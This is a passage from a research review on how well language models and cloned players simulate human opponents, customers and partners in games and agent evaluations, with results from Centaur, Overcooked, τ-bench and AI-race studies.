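Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 produced only 19 different sets of beliefs in 929 simulations, compared with 340 among the participants. Fine-tuning on about 30 people from a single version raised this to 244 or 374, depending on how the researchers chose the 30. The distance between the model's beliefs and people's also fell by at least half in every ethnic group, so the added variety was not just noise. Choosing equal numbers from each group did not consistently improve the match for minorities.

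This does not necessarily conflict with Skobelev and colleagues' finding that small samples can reduce variety. GPT-4.1 began with almost no variety to lose, and counting distinct answers is a less strict test than comparing how often answers match.

Training also brought the model's link between beliefs and actions closer to people's. People attacked the beach they considered most likely to be protected 24.7% of the time, while the original model did so almost always. Training on one version of the game reduced the model's rate by more than half, and training on a quarter of the participants from all eight versions brought it to about 24%. Adding versions also increased the number of people in the training data from about 30 to about 230, so the study cannot show which of the two mattered.

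Even so, the simulated players did not respond to the game as people did. In the human data, 13 of 22 regression coefficients were significant, showing for example how beliefs affected the choice of target. The best fine-tuned model reproduced ten of them with the right sign and added three effects that people did not show. A model's choices can therefore have about the right variety, and include the right number of odd ones, but depend on different factors than people's choices do. An AI agent that learns to influence such an opponent's beliefs may learn tactics that fail with people.

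### Building varied opponents from few records

Drawing each opponent's move from a well-fitted group distribution is enough for a one-round game, but not for a repeated one. A model trained on the shares in each round would turn the earlier population of constant cooperators and constant defectors into players who choose at random each round, and raising the temperature would not restore the two types, as Teo points out.

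Training on whole individual sessions can do better, because the model's input includes the player's own earlier choices. For the constant players, the loss is lowest when the model cooperates in the first round with probability 0.5 and repeats that choice in every later round. Grouping people by their full history would give the same optimum but offers little advantage, because after a few rounds almost every player has a unique history, so almost every distribution would come from one person.

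A small sample may also miss some types of people. If 5% of people are very stubborn bargainers, a pilot with 30 participants has a 21% chance of including none of them, compared with 0.6% for a pilot with 100. Fine-tuning can't teach the language model a type that is missing from the data, although the model may already produce something like it.

With a limited budget, it is probably better to spread participants across many versions of a game than to test one version heavily. Kolluri and colleagues' gains leveled off quickly as they added people to the same studies, and Oh and Gobet found a similar pattern in psychology experiments. For example, a researcher could recruit 300 people and assign 30 to each of ten versions. The answer shares for each version would be off by about nine percentage points, which is too much to train on them alone, but training on individual sessions would combine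 data from all 300 people. The researcher would then need to test the pool of opponents on people and versions left out of training, and compare it with a simple baseline such as a formula fitted to each recorded player.

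## Simulated counterparts that play whole games

Most of the tests described so far measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice. A simulated opponent has to choose its own moves against someone who responds to them, and a model that predicts held-out choices well can still play in ways that people don't.

### A rule that predicts a reversal but never makes one

Psychologists use reversal learning tasks to study how people adapt. In the version that Namazova and colleagues used, a player chooses 100 times between two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap without warning after 50 choices.

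Suppose a person chooses the first machine 53 times and then the second 47 times. A rule that repeats the last choice with probability 0.95 favors the machine the person chose on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, for an average NLL of 0.08. When the rule generates its own choices, it leaves a machine 5% of the time whatever the machine has paid, so it is no more likely to switch after the reversal than before it. A model that adapts to the rewards but picks the better machine only 85% of the time would have a worse NLL on the same person's choices, at least 0.16.

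A low average error also guarantees less in a long game. Over 100 rounds, an average excess NLL of 0.02 per choice does not usefully limit the total variation distance between whole games, because Pinsker's inequality then allows a distance of 1, the maximum.

### Why errors can grow with the square of the game's length

A model's mistakes also change the situations it has to respond to. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps.

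Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations like those in its training data. A mistake may take it somewhere the data don't cover, and in the worst case everything it does from then on is wrong. In a game of H steps, a first mistake at step t then spoils H − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

ε × [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = ε H(H + 1)/2

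With one mistake per 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.055 wrong steps in a 10-step game and about 5 in a 100-step game, so making the game 10 times as long raises the limit 92-fold. If the imitator recovered after each mistake, the expected numbers would be 0.01 and 0.1.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this growth as an inability to get back on track. Its severity in practice depends on the game. A chess clone that blunders usually reaches a position much like those people have reached by blundering, so it has examples to follow. Dizdarević and colleagues' cloned Hanabi players had no such examples, which is why so many of their three-player games ended with a score of zero.

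More recent theoretical results are partly more encouraging. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with the cross-entropy loss, which the chess clones also use, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and a single policy covers every step, the number of recorded games needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the length of the game. If the expert acts partly at random, as people do, the number can still grow with the square of that length, unless single mistakes do little harm.

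These results measure how much reward the imitator loses relative to the expert, so they don't guarantee a similar style of play. They also apply only when the imitator acts in the same environment as the expert did, and a new opponent changes that environment.

One remedy is to let the imitator play, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and add the answers to the training data. According to Foster and colleagues, this can reduce the growth to linear when mistakes are recoverable, but in the worst case it is no better than plain cloning. For a simulated opponent, it would mean paying people to take over games the program had started.

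### Centaur playing by itself

The dispute over whether Centaur relies on shortcuts is about its predictions. Namazova and colleagues also had Centaur play by itself, sampling each response from its probabilities at a temperature of 1.

In the reversal task, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama 3.1 70B but adapted less when it played alone. In some runs it settled on one machine and never left it, and in others it switched back and forth as if at random. When Llama played alone, its choices were closer to the expected reversal.

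The "participants" in this comparison were runs of a standard learning formula, not people. The formula moves its estimate of a machine's value halfway toward each new result, with settings that the researchers chose. The experiment therefore does not measure how far Centaur is from people, although a run that never switches is a bad sign, because people usually switch several trials after a reversal. According to the supplement, the Llama models were instruction-tuned, whereas Centaur started from the base model, so the difference between Centaur and Llama may not be due to fine-tuning on human choices.

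The other two tasks did use human data. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants match cards by color, shape or number and use feedback to work out which rule applies. The rule changes without warning. The data came from 375 undergraduates, a fifth of whom were held out for testing. Centaur had not trained on this task. It predicted the students' choices less well than a four-parameter learning model did, and when it played alone it made many more errors than people. It kept using rules that had stopped working and also abandoned rules that still worked.

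In the horizon task, which was in Centaur's training data, players make four instructed choices between two slot machines, then either one or six free choices. People with six choices left are more willing to try the machine that looks worse, because they can still use what they learn. Their share of optimal choices therefore starts lower in long games and rises as the game goes on. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialized model, but when it played the games itself, it did not show the effect of game length or a comparable rise in optimal choices.

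### Why two studies disagree about the horizon task

Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on the horizon task and concluded that it played like people. Its average reward was 54.12, compared with 52.78 for people, and it showed a similar preference for the machine it knew less about.

The two studies measured different things. Suppose one player picks the better machine 65%, 75%, 80%, 85%, 85% and 90% of the time over six free choices, while another picks it 80% of the time on every choice. Both average 80% and have the same expected total reward, but only the first explores early and benefits later. A preference for the less familiar machine also doesn't show whether a player explores for later benefit, because the preference could be equally strong in short and long games.

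The reward test was also lenient, because it checked whether the averages differed by less than 3 points when the standard deviation among people was 2.90. Both findings can therefore be correct, but the failure matters more for a simulated opponent, because one that ignores how many rounds are left would fail to reproduce much of what happens near the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Two more free-running tests in the *Nature* paper had better results. In the two-step task, players choose a spaceship that usually flies to a particular planet, then look for treasure there. Some people repeat choices that led to treasure, others work out which ship leads where, and many do both. Centaur's runs included all three kinds of player, so it reproduced some of the variety among people. In the other test, participants predicted how another player would act in economic games. Centaur was right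 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about an artificial player, which the human participants had also found harder to predict. None of these tests had Centaur play against an opponent that responded to its moves.

### Human averages from players who don't respond like people

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested interacting LLM agents but did not anchor them to human data. They repeated a large human experiment in which each participant played a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbors at once. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and players earned nothing otherwise. Each round, players saw what their neighbors had done and earned in the previous round, then made one choice that applied to all of them.

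One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbors each, and the other was an uneven network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbors each. In a control version, players' neighbors changed every round. The researchers first tried nine open language models on the lattice and kept a version of Llama 4, whose cooperation rate was closest to people's.

| Network | People: average cooperation (standard deviation) | Llama 4: average cooperation (standard deviation) |
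|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Uneven | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Lattice, changing neighbors | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Uneven, changing neighbors | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

As in the human groups, cooperation in the simulated groups fell in the early rounds and then leveled off, and it was about equal on the two fixed networks. Average cooperation was within 4 to 9 percentage points of the human averages, but this match is less impressive because the researchers had selected the model for its average.

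Individual simulated players were much too alike, except on the fixed uneven network. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared them with random players who all cooperate at the average human rate. The random players were closer to the human distribution despite having no strategy, though they had the advantage of the correct average. On the lattice with changing neighbors, the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution was 0.136 for the language model and 0.125 for the random players. On the fixed uneven network, it was 0.091 and 0.074. Varying the temperature or giving the model simple personas made little difference.

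The largest mismatch was in how players responded to their neighbors. When simulated players had just cooperated, their chance of cooperating again typically differed from that of human players by 22 to 40 percentage points, depending on the network. After defecting on the fixed lattice, simulated players became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbors cooperated, the reverse of the human pattern. Replacing a fifth of the players with ones who chose at random reduced some of these errors but did not remove them.

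A developer might use this simulation to test whether an agent can restore cooperation by forgiving its neighbors. Forgiveness would seem to backfire on the lattice, even though the simulated group cooperates at roughly the right level.

### People vary more than language models in an AI race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people in a game about competition between AI companies. In each round, two players choose between safe development, which advances them by 1 step, and unsafe development, which advances them by 1.5 steps and brings a higher immediate payoff. After round five, the game has a 0.2 probability of ending each round. When it ends, the leader wins 100 points but may lose everything, and this risk rises with the leader's share of unsafe choices.

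The human data came from an earlier experiment with 341 usable participants. The researchers sorted these people into four rough types according to how they opened and how they responded to the opponent and to their position in the race. They then assigned each model's games to the nearest type:

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Cautious start | Aggressive start | Catching up | Persistent |
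|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 3% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 2% | 78% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to people on average and was the only model that produced all four types. But when the researchers grouped games by their exact sequence of moves, 52% of its games fitted none of the common patterns. The opponent's last move best predicted people's choices, whereas the gap between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's, and the level of risk set at the start best predicted those of two Gemini models.

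The comparison probably exaggerates how narrow the models' behavior is. Each model played against copies of itself, so a cautious model always met a cautious opponent, while people met varied opponents. The researchers also compared 60 games per model with 340 human games in the sequence analysis, and a larger sample is likely to contain more patterns. A single model without personas is also closer to one person than to a population. A mixture of these models would cover more of the human range, but its weights would still need to be fitted to human data.

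In a side experiment, Pham and colleagues measured how feedback enlarges small differences. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, the same game with different stories. Changing the story shifted the model's rate of unsafe choices by at most 16.7 percentage points when it responded to recorded situations and its answers had no consequences. The largest shift was 34.0 points when its answers determined what happened next, even though its first-round choices had been identical. The model often lost track of the state of the game, so the numbers may not apply to stronger models.

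### How a trained agent finds the simulation's mistakes

An opponent that learns is a harder test of a simulated counterpart because it learns to exploit the counterpart's errors. During training, an agent tries many ways of playing and shifts toward those that earn the most. If a simulated bargainer is too generous in some situations and too stubborn in others, the errors may cancel out on average, but the agent learns to bring about the situations in which the bargainer is too generous.

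Suppose a cloned bargainer learned from people who almost never heard the same demand five times in a row. With little data on how people respond to this, the clone happens to accept. An agent trained against it could learn to demand 90 of 100 points five times in a row and get them, while most people would walk away. The clone's NLL on held-out games would not reveal this error, since those games rarely contain such sequences either.

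Choosing among finished agents causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose 100 agents would each earn 50 points with people, and their simulated scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The agent with the best simulated score will appear to earn about 62 points, although it is no better than the rest. The problem is worse in training because training compares far more than 100 variants and the errors it finds are repeatable.

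Training against a clone can work. BRBot learned the best response to cloned Diplomacy players and still scored above average with people. But an agent's score against the simulation it trained on is likely to overstate how well it plays with people.

### Cloned and real partners in Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* compares how agents perform with cloned partners and with real ones in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put onions in pots, and deliver as much soup as possible in 400 time steps. The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used these recordings to build two clones, one for training agents and one for testing them.

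The cloned cooks sometimes repeated an action indefinitely, such as walking into each other, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same place. The cooks also scored well below people in two kitchens.

The simulated and human tests used the same three kinds of agent. One had trained with copies of itself, one with a varied group of other agents, and one with the first clone. When paired with the second clone, the agent trained with the first clone did much better than the other two, which struggled to match even a clone playing in their place.

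Sixty people then played with one agent each. The agent trained with a clone was again significantly better overall, but its lead was smaller than in simulation. It came first in three kitchens and was roughly level with the best alternative in the other two.

The researchers suggest that this happened because people adapt to their partner and the clone doesn't. In one kitchen, the agents trained without human data kept taking a particular route to the serving counter even when their partner was in the way, and people learned to step aside. A clone trained on games between people would not have learned to do this, so it made inflexible agents look worse than they were.

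Small differences between clones can greatly affect how well a planning agent plays. The agent did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops when it used the first clone as its model and played with the second, even though both clones were trained on play from the same group of people. Real people would differ from either clone more than the clones differ from each other. As a remedy, the paper suggests periodically collecting new games between people and the current agent and retraining the clone on them.

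### Customer-service agents with simulated and real customers

Two studies from 2026 used people in place of the simulated customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The agent must carry out requests such as changing a flight or returning an order, and succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state.

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. The people were harder to serve partly because they revealed less information. For example, 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

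The researchers also scored each simulated customer from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people, combining how it wrote, how often the agent succeeded, and how it rated the conversation. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 76.0. The four models fine-tuned to act like users or people in general scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the 69.5 of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model of similar size. Fine-tuning on other conversations therefore did not make up for a lack of data from the task itself. Describing the observed differences to GPT-5-mini in its prompt made some features more humanlike but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

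The success rates need some caution because people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench counted as failures. The gap of up to 14 points shows that real and simulated customers led to different database results, but it doesn't measure a difference in satisfaction.

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation both underestimated and overestimated an agent's success with people. They chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five attempts with simulated customers. With American participants, the same agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time. Averaged over all six levels, success was 45.2% with people and, by construction, 50% in simulation. Those averages differ by only 4.8 points, but the typical gap at a given level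 was 15 points.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably a statistical artifact. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five attempts, so some of these tasks were easier than they looked. This cannot easily explain the shortfall on the moderate tasks, which goes in the other direction.

The simulation also represented some groups better than others. The typical gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the Black speakers (39.4% against 50.6%). Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%, nearly as large a change as the 11.2-point difference in success between the two groups.

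### Whether simulated negotiators rank agents correctly

A developer may only need to know which of two agents is better, and a biased simulation could still get that right. The Overcooked simulation at least identified the best agent correctly. The customer-service studies can't show whether their simulations would rank agents correctly, because each used only one agent in its human trials.

Evidence from simulated experiments suggests caution about relying on simulated counterparts. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares simulated results with published human findings. Where people had shown a positive or negative effect, half of the simulated results had the opposite sign or showed no effect. Of the simulated effects compared for size, 54% were less than half or more than twice as large as the human ones, and overestimates were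 more common than underestimates. These effects came from changing an experiment rather than an opponent, but choosing between agents also depends on getting the sign of a difference right.

There is little direct evidence for negotiation. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) calls the findings mixed on whether people negotiate with AI as they do with one another. *PieArena* (2026) includes human data that could be used to test simulated sellers. In a classroom exercise, students played sellers against one of two randomly assigned versions of an AI buyer and completed 89 sessions. A researcher could run simulated sellers against the same two buyers and check whether the version that did better against students also did better in simulation, and by how much.

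*Personality engineering with AI agents* recommends combining large experiments between AI agents with smaller human samples that reveal where the results differ. People in the human sample have to play with the agents the researcher wants to compare, because the simulation's error can depend on the agent. In Overcooked, the clone seems to have underrated inflexible agents more than adaptable ones, so a correction based on one kind would have been wrong for the other. If an agent later trains against the simulation, it needs new games with people, because it may have learned to exploit errors in the simulation that earlier agents never encountered.
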